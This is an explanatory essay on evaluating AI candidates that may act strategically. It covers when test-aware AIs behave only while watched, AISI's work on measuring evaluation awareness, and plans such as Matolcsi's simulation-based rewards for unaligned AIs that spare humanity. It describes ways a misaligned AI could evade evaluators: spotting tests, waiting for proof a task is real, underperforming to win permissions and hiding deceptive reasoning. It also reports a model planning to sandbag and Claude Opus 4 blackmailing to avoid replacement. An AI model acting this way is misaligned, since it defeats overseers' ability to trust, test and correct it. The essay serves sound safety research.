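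A long clean record can also mislead an evaluator who overlooks that the AI may be acting strategically. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. It faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a fixed 1% of tasks, a clean record would leave a chance of less than 1 in 20,000 that the assistant was misaligned. But if a misaligned assistant can choose its own rate, can't recognise the tests and gains nothing from writing secure code, it will misbehave in about one in 1,000 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, lets it plant about ten vulnerabilities in the real tasks. A clean record then leaves a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

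### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Few tests would look exactly like reality. Suppose a candidate forgets earlier tests but gets a signal about whether it is being tested. The signal reads "real" in 90% of real cases and 20% of tests. The candidate behaves well whenever it thinks the chance of a test is at least 25%. By the earlier comparison of gains and losses, it would use this threshold if it stood to lose three times as much by failing a test as it could gain by defecting in reality.

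With one test per real case, a "real" signal leaves the candidate with a chance of being in a test of

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 18%

so it defects. With ten tests per real case, the same signal leaves it with

(10 × 0.2) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 69%

so it behaves, even when the case is real. Two tests would have been enough, since they give 31%.

The ten tests make this candidate behave every time, so an evaluator that watches only its conduct cannot tell it from a conditional cooperator. The single test restrains it much less but exposes it one time in five, when the signal wrongly reads "real". The misaligned AI in the table gave itself away more often because it would rather stay undeployed than be deployed and behave, whereas this candidate is willing to behave for as long as it has to.

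The number of tests needed depends on how often the signal reads "real" during a test. If it did so in only 1% of tests, the evaluator would need 30 tests to keep this candidate behaving well, and at 0.1% it would need 300. If the signal never read "real" in a test, no number of tests would be enough. Chen and colleagues reach a similar condition for screening. As long as every signal the AI could receive also appears in tests with some minimum probability, enough tests will expose almost any misaligned AI of the kind in the table. With R at 9 and the signal used here, such an AI passes ten tests 31% of the time, compared with 13% when it has no signal. With the signal, it passes a hundred tests 4% of the time.

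The condition fails if an AI can sometimes be certain that a task is real. Let q be the chance that the real task comes with unmistakable proof that it is real. A misaligned AI that behaves until it has proof can expect 9q − (1 − q) from deployment, which is positive when q exceeds 10%. With enough tests, this becomes its best plan, and it behaves in all of them. Kovařík and colleagues describe such an AI as waiting for a green flag, and an evaluator learns nothing about it from further tests. If tests are often recognisable as tests and real tasks are seldom recognisable as real, an AI that sees no sign of a test infers that the task is probably real and misbehaves, sometimes during a test. So an evaluator gains more from making sure that its tests include everything found in real tasks than from removing every flaw in the tests.

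### Once the successor has control

A handover is about as clear a sign as there could be that the test is over, and after a real one the evaluator has nothing left to withhold. A released civilisation can meet its evaluator, examine the machine that ran it, and find more computing power than anyone could have spared for a test. In the example with ten tests, the candidate starts with odds of ten to one in favour of a test and stops behaving well when they fall below one to three, so it needs evidence thirty times as likely in reality as in a test. The evaluator could stage false releases, but it would have to simulate its own world convincingly for as long as a patient refuser was prepared to wait.

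This is awkward for the handover rule, which depends on what a successor does once it has a real world and a candidate of its own. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) that cooperated only to be released will refuse once the probability it assigns to being in a simulation drops below its threshold. Its good conduct in the test was sincere in a way, since it was better off cooperating there, but that conduct gives the evaluator little evidence of what it will do next. A rule that rewards cooperation with release therefore also rewards agents that cooperate only to be released.

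Release may not settle the question entirely, though. The successor takes over the evaluator's position, and the evaluator may have handed over because it suspected that it was inside a larger simulation. If the evaluator couldn't rule this out, the successor probably can't either, so it still has an incentive to cooperate in case it is being tested. That incentive ends when some successor finds good evidence that nobody is simulating its world. After that, the chain depends on agents that cooperate for other reasons.

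An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may keep to a cooperative policy even outside a test. But an uncooperative agent could also follow UDT and keep to a policy of behaving well only during tests. *The Ultimate Testing Grounds*, a forum post, proposes testing an AI in any situation that people can describe precisely, such as a chance to launch the world's nuclear weapons, by making it act as though nobody could detect or stop it. A commenter objected that an AI following UDT would foresee that the situation would be used as a test, treat the whole thing as a Newcomb problem, and behave well until it met a situation outside the test. An evaluator who knows that a candidate follows UDT would therefore still need to know what the candidate values and which policy it has chosen.

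A misaligned candidate may also behave less well before release if it has little to lose by failing the test. Chen and colleagues note that this could happen if it expected the developer to replace it with another AI that wanted the same things. If most candidates are refusers, one that mainly wants some refuser to inherit the world has less to fear from failing. That makes it easier to catch, but its replacement is likely to be another refuser that the evaluator must also catch.

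### Evidence that a refuser cannot copy

Selecting candidates for good behaviour can produce ones that behave well only when tested, even if none of them reasons about tests. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to exclude those that replicated too quickly. The researchers measured replication during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others. An evaluator that evolves civilisations and keeps the cooperative ones could get the same result. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that using a wider range of tests can shift misbehaviour into conditions that distinguish deployment from evaluation, without removing it.

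Examining a candidate's reasoning as well as its conduct may help, but selecting candidates for their reasoning can make that evidence unreliable too. When OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the signs but continued the behaviour.

An evaluator would do better with evidence that an uncooperative candidate can't produce. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) relies on a limit of this kind, which is that an AI can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. In one of the paper's examples, a designer tests an AI and then decides which actions to permit. The designer wants the action to match the facts, but the AI wants it to differ from them by some amount, called its bias. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer can give more freedom to those that show more ability. The more biased AIs can't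 pass for capable ones, and the designer does as well as if it had known every AI's ability and bias. But if more capable AIs are more biased, a capable AI can underperform to get the permissions meant for weaker, more trustworthy ones. Testing then doesn't help, and the designer's best policy is to offer every AI the same permissions.

Before a handover, the most useful ability to test for might be skill at telling conditional cooperators from refusers. A civilisation without this skill can't fake it, and can't apply the rule however kind it is. But a refuser may have the skill and never intend to use it. An evaluator can therefore use the test to reject incompetent candidates, but can use it to identify cooperative ones only if candidates with the skill also tend to cooperate, and the argument so far doesn't guarantee that.

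### Signs that AI models recognise tests

Today's AI systems already show some of the behaviour that these theoretical models describe. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, in a test whose documentation stated that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. The model worked out the correct answers and planned to get some wrong to stay below the 50% threshold. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct answers. An evaluator that saw only the answers would have found nothing wrong, even though the model answered honestly partly because it suspected a test.

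Suspicion doesn't always have this effect, and models may not always be suspicious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in 2025, describes a test scenario in which the model expected a different model to replace it. In 84% of cases it resorted to blackmail, threatening to reveal an affair, so the test did reveal bad behaviour. The scenario also involved an agent facing its own successor, though nobody had asked the agent to choose that successor.

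Measuring how often a model recognises a test is harder than finding examples. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, approaches this. Its researchers collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to compare with records of tests. To measure *prompted* awareness, they ask a model in various ways to tell the two kinds of record apart. To measure *unprompted* awareness, they have another model search test records for any mention of being tested, and people check what it flags. They also ask the model after a task whether it was being evaluated. Searching for remarks is likely to undercount awareness, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it, while a direct question may itself suggest to the model that it was tested.

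The comparison lets the researchers separate two reasons a model might suspect a test. The environment can look artificial, which better engineering might fix, or the task itself can be one that models never encounter in ordinary use. According to the case study, the second problem may be unavoidable, since many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A handover is an extreme case. Few civilisations will ever be asked to give away a world, so the request itself is a reason to suspect a test.

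### Cooperation with copies and with strangers

The acausal part of the handover argument needs agents that cooperate with others like themselves. Some language models reason this way about their copies. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Kimi K2.6 played one-shot games against another instance of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. In one version, the players were market stallholders who could hold their price or slash it. Before training, Kimi recognised that slashing was the dominant choice. After going back and forth at length and bringing up Hofstadter's superrationality, it held its price on the grounds that its copy would reason identically.

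The researchers then trained the model on 32 such prompts. In each round they sampled 16 attempts at a prompt, scored each one by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If half the group cooperates, a defector scores 1.07 and a cooperator −0.07. Defectors score higher at every other mixture too, so training favours defection. Training ran for 70 steps, until the model's behaviour settled.

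The change spread beyond the games. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, over 1,000 samples. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory (EDT) to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, the model answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The researchers designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, the result shows that an agent's disposition to cooperate with copies can depend on how someone scored its earlier games. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each favoured functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that also recommends cooperating with a copy, in 100 attempts out of 100.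 The researchers don't report whether either model acts on this stated opinion when something is at stake.

An agent willing to cooperate with a stranger still has to predict whether the stranger reasons as it does. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied situations in which agents can't communicate. Commenting on related work, Chan argued that superrational reasoning seems to help some recent models avoid defecting against identical copies, but that a model which simply expects others to reason likewise may be exploited. Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable in this way. The finding stated in the title of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) makes the problem worse. Its experiments include games against fixed strategies (thirteen for the cooperation games), so that every model faces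 the same opponents. If models from different companies and generations differ mainly in how they cooperate, a model that assumes the others reason as it does will mispredict how they cooperate.

Models that can't communicate have trouble converging on the same answer, even when they have no temptation to defect. *Can LLMs Coordinate?* tested five models on 75 short prompts, with instructions to match one another's answers. They did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe", for which the obvious answer was Paris, and worse on open-ended ones. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible four. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But civilisations guessing what others mean by "the same rule" face a problem closer to the open-ended prompts, and they share far less background than models trained on much the same text.

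An evaluator has an easier job than a stranger because it can watch the agent first. Researchers at MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety research, developed a method for forecasting a model's behaviour in new scenarios from its behaviour in five to ten samples. The forecasts accounted for 51% of the variation on average and 70% at best. They would give an evaluator a useful start, provided the model behaves in the samples as it would elsewhere.

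## Promising rewards to successors that spare their predecessors

An evaluator can refuse to hand its world to a candidate it distrusts, but a civilisation may also lose control to a successor it never chose, such as an unaligned AI that takes over by force. The civilisation then has nothing left to withhold, so any reward for sparing it must come from elsewhere. Similar civilisations that kept control of their own AI could simulate takeovers and reward the successors that behave well. A real successor would then have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations.

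The earliest version of this idea that David Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on SL4, an online message board. Bostrom later discussed it briefly in his book *Superintelligence*, under the name "anthropic capture". *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns it into a detailed plan and defends it at length against Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

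### The plan

In Matolcsi's plan, a civilisation that has built an aligned superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe uses a small share of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over its world. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the civilisation can use real planets with a false sky and watch them with tiny robots.

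When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the evaluators watch what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It should also change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the evaluators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it, and it gets at most a computer to run on.

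The AI has to change its code before it becomes much cleverer or starts testing whether its world is simulated. That way, an AI outside a simulation will already have bound itself if it later becomes sure that nobody is watching.

Suppose that a successor wants as many real paperclips as possible. Sparing its predecessors costs it one planet if it is outside and earns it ten if it is inside. If p is its credence that it is inside, sparing them is better when

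10p > 1 − p

or when p exceeds 1/11, about 9%. An AI that mainly wants to survive, or to finish some limited task, should need even less persuading, because it has little use for one more planet.

Matolcsi hoped to get more from an AI of that kind. The evaluators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI aligned with its predecessors. It would have a 50% chance of survival if it only spared them, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. After the discussion, he thought this part would probably fail because other simulators could make the same AI similar offers.

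The plan offers little protection during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward with each person it kills, but an AI racing to take over first has a whole universe at stake if it is not in a simulation, so losing part of a ten-planet reward wouldn't stop it from using weapons of mass destruction. Ryan Greenblatt, who supported much of the plan, added that the AI has to make its largest sacrifices at this stage, when it may still be poor at predicting what distant civilisations will do.

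The simulations also raise a moral problem. Matolcsi would prefer actors or unconscious imitations to play the simulated people, and if that isn't possible, he wants the people to have an afterlife good enough to make them glad they existed. The AI can't be replaced in this way, because if evaluators never simulated conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know it wasn't in a simulation. Matolcsi therefore thinks that even an AI that refuses to cooperate should end up glad it was created. This doesn't work for an AI that could never be glad of its existence, since it would know that such evaluators had not made it.

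### What the survivors have to pay

In an earlier essay, Soares had argued against several ways of bargaining with an unaligned AI. He said that nobody can get half the universe from it in exchange for less than half a universe, or compensate it with what it gives them, and that it would ignore threats. Matolcsi agreed with most of this, but he asks the AI for only one planet, the reward comes from civilisations that kept control, and he doesn't want to punish anyone. Soares at first thought the offer required the AI to give up everything for a small reward. When Greenblatt corrected him, he accepted that the offer could be worth taking and asked whether the survivors would have enough resources to provide the reward.

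Whether successors gain from sparing their predecessors depends on how many civilisations survive. Let s be the share that keep control, so that there are (1 − s)/s failures for each survivor. If the real successor gives up one planet in each failure, successors as a group gain only if each survivor gives them more than (1 − s)/s planets. If s is 1%, each survivor must give more than 99 planets, such as ten in each of ten simulations or a hundred in one.

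Soares therefore argued that the number of simulations did not matter, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all worlds cares only about the total reward. Matolcsi accepted this for such an AI. He still wanted to run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might not reason this way, and one that would ignore a small chance of a huge reward might respond to a high chance of being simulated. Lucius Bushnaq, another participant, replied that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own early life using few resources, which would make its younger self confident that it could ignore the offer. Matolcsi thought that running such simulations would be easy, but that the AI would find it hard to match the resources people would devote to saving Earth.

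Sparing humanity may also require the AI to give up more than one planet. Stripping the Earth for materials could be the fastest way to start an industry in space, so sparing its people might delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If expanding aliens are also claiming territory, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. The table shows how much each survivor would have to give up, using the higher figure for a one-year delay.

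| Share that keep control (s) | If sparing people costs one planet | If it costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 planets | 1 part in 11 million of a universe |
| 1% | 99 planets | 1 part in a million |
| 1 in a million | a million planets | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million planets | everything |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | 4 × 10²² planets | more than they have |

If an AI gives up only a planet by sparing its predecessors, survivors could be extremely rare and still have enough resources to reward it. The plan is much more fragile if sparing them also delays the AI by a year. Matolcsi doubts that an AI would mind the delay so much, because it would want time to think before sending out probes it might lose control of, and it could build its first factories on Mars.

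### How rare the survivors might be

The last row of the table comes from Soares. He was considering the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches. Some branches that separated from ours recently might succeed where we fail, and people there would have the most reason to rescue us. But the difficulty of alignment may already have settled the outcome in nearly all of these branches, even though nobody knows which way, so someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success shouldn't conclude that 20% of branches succeed. If it would take 75 lucky coin tosses to turn failure into success, only one branch in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) survives. That is roughly the number of stars within reach, so the survivors could barely secure one star for each failed branch even if they gave away everything.

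Matolcsi answered that the civilisations offering the reward needn't have diverged from ours so recently. One that diverged 200 years ago could easily think of the same plan, since it only requires some people who are unsure how alignment will go. Soares agreed that survivors are more common if the divergence is earlier, but said they would also have many more failed civilisations to rescue and less reason to favour ours.

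Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that the figure of 2⁷⁵ was hard to reconcile with Soares's choice of career. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. His birth depended on tiny chance events, so a single change a few decades ago could have produced someone equally useful. Even if he only avoided an illness by chance and worked one extra week, the risk would fall by about one in ten trillion, which is billions of times more than one in 2⁷⁵. Matolcsi thought that if chance really made so little difference, Soares would do more good by buying bednets against malaria.

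Soares replied that an uncertain outcome can be worth working on even if physics has already determined it. But he agreed that 75 coin tosses would probably be plenty if they started 50 years ago. He had meant the figure to apply most clearly to people who could already hear the AI's factories coming. His best guess was that it would take more than 75 tosses starting from the present, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

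Greenblatt's figure doesn't make the plan safe either. If only one civilisation in ten billion survives, each survivor can easily give up ten billion planets, but a year's delay for every failed civilisation would require it to give up a hundred universes. Greenblatt and Matolcsi both acknowledged that survival rates this low would make the trade difficult.

### How much weight a simulated world deserves

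Soares also argued that the AI could be almost certain it was outside. Let w be the weight it gives to being in a real branch of the universe. If it is inside, it must also be the particular AI that the simulators chose out of everything they might have simulated. If they were choosing among about 2ᴺ equally plausible AIs, the weight of being inside falls to

w × 2⁻ᴺ

When N is 30, there are about a billion possibilities, so the simulators would have to run about a billion simulations before the AI considered itself as likely to be inside a simulation as outside one.

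He compared the simulators' task to reconstructing the history of a gas that starts squeezed into the corner of a box and spreads to fill it. Anyone can write down a plausible arrangement of the gas's particles, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, survivors can easily invent plausible civilisations, but they will seldom invent one that exists.

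Matolcsi replied that the AI is no better than the simulators at telling which civilisations are real. It may find its planet's gravity or its makers' two eyes surprising, but these facts are equally surprising whether or not it is in a simulation. The factor 2⁻ᴺ therefore applies to both possibilities and cancels out. Suppose that half of all civilisations keep control and each of those simulates two takeovers. Then 100 civilisations produce 50 real successors and 100 simulated ones. A successor that knows only this should think it has a two in three chance of being in a simulation.

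A commenter called dxu objected that this fails for an ideal reasoner that gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. In dxu's view, a program that computes the universe and then picks out a simulation inside it has to be longer than one that picks out a real planet. Matolcsi didn't see why, since pointing to a computer on a distant planet should take no more information than pointing to the Earth. Soares agreed with dxu, because the program also has to specify which of the 2ᴺ possible simulations the computer is running.

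Matolcsi and Soares could not persuade each other, so they agreed to stake $100 on the verdict of three judges. While they were working out the terms in private, Matolcsi changed Soares's mind, and Soares withdrew the objection. Instead of inventing civilisations, the simulators can find real aliens who are about to launch an unaligned AI, and stay hidden until it takes over. Even if the simulators do invent worlds, AIs that can't tell which worlds are real control more resources as a group by accepting the offer.

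dxu still disagreed. Most invented worlds match nothing real, so an ideal reasoner whose world matched a real branch that nobody had simulated would know that it was outside. Soares accepted part of this. He agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool, and that the simulators' buying power would fall sharply if they couldn't fool it, but he noted that the method of watching real aliens would still work. The discount thus matters less for a young AI with limited knowledge than for one that has had time to study its situation, which is another reason for Matolcsi to want the AI to bind itself early.

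Soares thought his concession left room for a simpler plan. A surviving civilisation that meets an unaligned AI in space can offer it a star in exchange for saved copies of the people it replaced, without having fooled it beforehand. An AI that expects such offers has a reason to keep copies. But an AI that kills everyone and stores their minds for sale hasn't spared them in the sense Matolcsi meant.

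### What happens if civilisations fail together

In effect, civilisations that make these promises are insuring one another. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt gives an example with three planets. Each has an independent 50% chance of losing control, and each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. If any planet that keeps control gives up resources to save the rest, people die only if all three fail, so each planet's risk of extinction falls from 50% to 12.5%.

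The example depends on the failures being independent. If there is an 80% chance that all three share the same fate, the risk falls only to 42.5%. Soares thinks that fates probably are largely shared, because in many of the worlds where we fail, alignment is too hard for any civilisation as careless as ours. More competent civilisations would be safe, but they might not want to join us. He compared us to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks healthy people to share the cost of his cancer insurance, which they might do as charity but not as insurance.

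Greenblatt replied that everyone would have wanted to sign up before knowing who was competent, and that under updateless decision theory (UDT) an agent should keep such a bargain afterwards. This is counterfactual mugging with civilisational competence in place of the coin. Soares had no objection to paying when the unknown fact is something like a distant digit of π. But he argued that competence is closely tied to how a civilisation reasons, and that a civilisation that agreed not to consider it would lose more than the insurance was worth. He likened the offer to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. Greenblatt thought Soares was treating us as if we had no chance of being one of the payers, although Soares seemed to give us about a 15% chance of avoiding a takeover.

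A 2025 post that cites Matolcsi raises the possibility that, if shared mistakes are the main danger, civilisations could try to make different ones. Suppose there are two equally promising approaches to alignment and only one works. If all three planets choose the same approach, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies. If each planet tosses a coin, the chance that all three choose the wrong approach is 12.5%, and otherwise the planets that chose correctly can again rescue the others. Tossing coins doesn't help if both approaches fail.

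Soares summed up Greenblatt's case with a rough estimate. Suppose that each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on rescuing the others, that one civilisation in a thousand survives, and that the AI spends only a thousandth of what it receives on its predecessors, because of distance, transaction costs and its need for a good profit. The predecessors then get

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

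or a trillionth of the universe. If there are 10²² stars within reach, that is ten billion stars, which sounds like more than enough for one planet's people.

But on Ord's figure, a trillionth of the universe would compensate the AI for less than two days of delay, and on the higher figure with aliens, for less than an hour. If the AI took no profit, the same share would cover five years on Ord's figure or about five weeks on the higher one. Greenblatt's own estimate is more hopeful. If evolved life controls 1% of all resources and spends a millionth of that on rescues, the total is one part in 100 million, which is just enough to cover a year of delay on the higher figure.

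The estimate also shrinks in proportion to the number of survivors. If only one civilisation in a billion keeps control, a trillionth becomes a millionth of a trillionth. That is still about ten thousand stars, but it makes up for only a fraction of a second's delay. Soares thought the rewards might have some effect, but that other influences on our fate, including better offers to the AI, would probably far outweigh them.

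### Whether survivors would keep the promise

Civilisations that keep control would have to carry out this plan with resources they could use for themselves. Soares expected them to prefer improving lives in their own universe to rescuing people elsewhere, partly because he thought one large universe would be more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones. Matolcsi agreed that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, because it gives up several planets to save one. But many people especially don't want their friends and children to die, and they could use their own share of the universe for the plan. The plan needs only a few such people to survive and keep control of their resources.

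A commenter suggested that a survivor could instead simulate people who are about to die and rescue them from the simulation, without rewarding any AI. This may be a better use of resources for someone who only wants more people to live, but it wouldn't help someone who wants the original people to keep living on the original Earth. Matolcsi admitted this wish was hard to fit into a consistent moral theory, but he still thought fulfilling it was worth a few planets.

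The survivors would hand over the reward only after they knew they were safe, so an AI has reason to doubt that they would do it. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, said that nothing people do today would bind their descendants after superintelligence arrives. He compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi thought that a rich adult might well honour a vow to spend one part in 100 million of his fortune that way, but Wei Dai doubted that future people would feel they owed anything to their former selves. Extra money usually matters less to someone already rich, whereas future utilitarians might value every extra planet as much as the last, and so might resent giving up even a tiny share.

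The commenter Buck thought people shouldn't bind themselves even if they could, because acausal bargaining may expose them to dangers, such as blackmail, that nobody yet understands. He would promise only to think carefully about the plan later. Matolcsi worried that his future self would think carefully and conclude that he was a total utilitarian after all. In the end, Matolcsi promised to support the plan, and to spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, unless some serious and currently unknown problem came up.

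An AI doesn't need to be sure that a promise will be kept. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluators will keep theirs, its expected reward inside a simulation falls from ten planets to five, and sparing people is still better if p, its probability of being in a simulation, exceeds 1/6 (about 17%). Survivors who keep the promise can also make up for those who don't. If 1% of civilisations survived and only one survivor in a thousand kept the promise, each one that did would owe 99,000 planets, or about a thousandth of a universe if every failure involved a year's delay.

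As with a handover by an outside civilisation, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) gains nothing by rewarding the AI, while a follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) rewards it without needing a promise. Greenblatt thought that advance commitments mainly help people who follow evidential decision theory (EDT) and care much less about other worlds than about their own. These people have a reason to reward the AI while their own survival is in doubt, because their willingness is evidence about what others will do. They lose that reason once they are safe. So the AI needs an estimate of how the survivors will reason more than it needs their promises. Matolcsi hoped his post would help with that estimate, since an AI that read it would learn that at least some people in its world wanted to give the reward.

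An AI might also understand the argument but not take unseen simulators seriously enough to give up a real planet. Matolcsi counted this among the most serious objections to his plan. He guessed that such an AI would be less likely to manage a complicated takeover, but noted that some people are shrewd about politics and deception and still would never act on a simulation argument.

### Karma tests

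An AI might also become certain that no survivors exist to reward it. If it works out that alignment is so hard that civilisations like its predecessors' always fail, it can conclude that none of them ever gets rich enough to run simulations. An April 2025 post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, proposes preventing this conclusion by giving the simulated agent false beliefs about logic itself.

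A simulator can edit an agent's mind so that the agent never notices certain truths, and edit what the agent sees so that false mathematics appears to work, though it can't make 2 + 2 equal 5. The simulator changes the agent's beliefs about what the post calls "kingmaker logic", the part of mathematics and logic that determines what kind of agent ends up ruling the universe. The agent then wrongly believes that it has absolute power and that no rival could have won unless logic were different. The simulator watches how the agent treats weaker agents.

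In one example, a group of old women rule a simulated world by magic. Whenever they try to reason about the universe from first principles, the simulator adjusts their thinking so they seem to prove that magic must exist. If they torture anyone, actors take the victims' places. If someone notices a contradiction, the simulator rewinds her thoughts and edits them again. After a few years, it brings the rulers out of the simulation and tells them the truth. It gives the merciful far more resources than the cruel but punishes nobody, partly because it might be in a karma test itself. That suspicion would also give survivors who had promised rewards a causal reason to keep their word.

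A real AI that knew about such tests could no longer conclude that nobody will reward it just because it can prove that its predecessors always lose. The post's author doesn't expect this to worry the AI much, and hopes only that it will spend a billionth of the universe on weaker agents, just in case. If 10²² stars are in reach, that would be ten trillion stars.

Karma tests are also meant to make the trade less zero-sum. An AI that follows UDT and wants paperclips in every world will spare people only in exchange for more paperclips, which the survivors must give up resources to provide. A trade across different ways logic might have turned out reduces a risk for both sides. The AI gets something if alignment is easy and civilisations usually keep control, and people get something if alignment is hard and they usually lose control. One side still gives something up whichever case is true,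 so the trade's appeal depends on neither side knowing yet which it is.

One commenter thought people running strange tests would give an AI little evidence about what more powerful civilisations do, and doubted that anyone could deceive every part of a superintelligence's mind. The author answered that the test subjects could be of human intelligence, and that a friendly superintelligence could run the tests much later. Matolcsi found the idea interesting but thought such deep doubt might leave the AI with nothing to reason from. The AI would have to guess what a simulator with different logic wanted, and it couldn't trust the rule that simpler guesses are more likely. He preferred to start with trades between branches that split off during the current race to build AI, and move on to stranger partners later. He saw a decent chance that trade across different logics would never work.

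In reply, the author suggested a narrower test that changes only the agent's estimate of how likely it was to win and rewards it directly for sharing with its predecessors. This leaves the rest of its reasoning intact and makes clearer whom it should spare. Matolcsi's original plan had similarly included tampering with a simulated AI's thinking so that it underestimated its predecessors' chances. A real AI that reached the same low estimate would then have less reason to trust it. He wasn't sure this tampering would be ethical, and he thought the plan might work without it. The evaluators could instead simulate civilisations less competent than their own, so that an AI that had easily defeated its makers would still suspect that better-organised civilisations had survived elsewhere.

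## Handling simulators with conflicting aims

An agent that hopes for a reward from its simulators needs to know what they reward. An evaluator looking for a conditional cooperator wants the candidate to hand over its world, but someone else could simulate the same candidate and release it only if it refuses. In the earlier example, cooperating raised the chance of release by 80 percentage points, and a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) cooperated if it put the chance of being in a simulation above about 6%. If 30% of the simulations are run by people who reward refusal and test for it equally well, cooperating raises the chance of release by only 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 80 = 32 points, and the threshold rises to about 14%. If the two kinds of simulation are equally common, the hope of release gives the agent no reason to choose either action.

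### An AI that wants only to be chosen

The Universal Alignment Test is an AI design that depends entirely on what simulators want. In *A robust pointer to human values*, Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues describe an AI whose only aim is that an agent with goals like its own controls the world one level up, where its simulators live. They suppose that some civilisations can run simulations as detailed as our world but haven't solved alignment. These "aligning simulators" watch how different AI designs treat the people who built them, and give control of their own world to a design that treats its creators well. An AI that wants to be chosen should therefore serve its apparent creators.

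The simulators want an AI that serves whoever built it, not one that guesses what its simulators value and pursues that. Suppose the AI guesses that they love music and fills our world with orchestras. The simulators could predict that the same design, running in their world, would ignore their values and guess at those of whoever was simulating *them*. Serving its builders works even if the simulators don't share our values and the AI doesn't know theirs.

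The simulators may notice that the AI serves its creators only to be chosen. Green and colleagues think this shouldn't deter them from choosing it, because the AI would have the same motive in the simulators' world. The AI gives no weight to worlds that nobody is simulating, so it acts as if it has simulators even when it is almost certain that it doesn't. It would therefore keep cooperating, unlike candidates that cooperate only to be released, which stop once they are convinced that nobody is watching.

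But the AI may then be basing everything it does on a tiny set of possibilities. As the set shrinks, its contents become harder to predict and easier for someone else to influence. Green and colleagues expect this to get worse as the AI's civilisation spreads across galaxies, since few conceivable simulators could run anything so large. They hope the AI would shut itself down early on, after building a successor that cares about people directly. Simulators who worried about their own distant future would have reason to favour a design that did this.

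The AI would also have a reason to keep what it learns about alignment to itself, because simulators who solved alignment wouldn't need this design. But secrecy would make it harder for the simulators to check that the AI was safe. The AI might also waste resources on impressing them, perhaps by displaying useful equations across the night sky. Green and colleagues aren't very concerned, because they would be very happy with an AI that filled only the Milky Way with flourishing life, and about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

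### A bribe from a hostile simulator

In an earlier version of the design, the AI wanted only to be run in the world that might be simulating it, which made it easy to corrupt. A hostile superintelligence that wants paperclips could simulate the AI and commit to running it outside the simulation if, and only if, it immediately builds a paperclip maximiser. The AI might do so because it can't tell whether it is in that simulation. If it isn't, it will have turned its creators' world into paperclips for a superintelligence that could never have reached them. This is called *acausal bribery*, and here the briber needs little more than a computer to run the AI.

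Other designs have a similar weakness. Suppose an AI is built to serve the programmers who cause the keystrokes it receives. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* warns that a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of such an AI. The AI might then conclude that the superintelligence was the most likely cause of its keystrokes.

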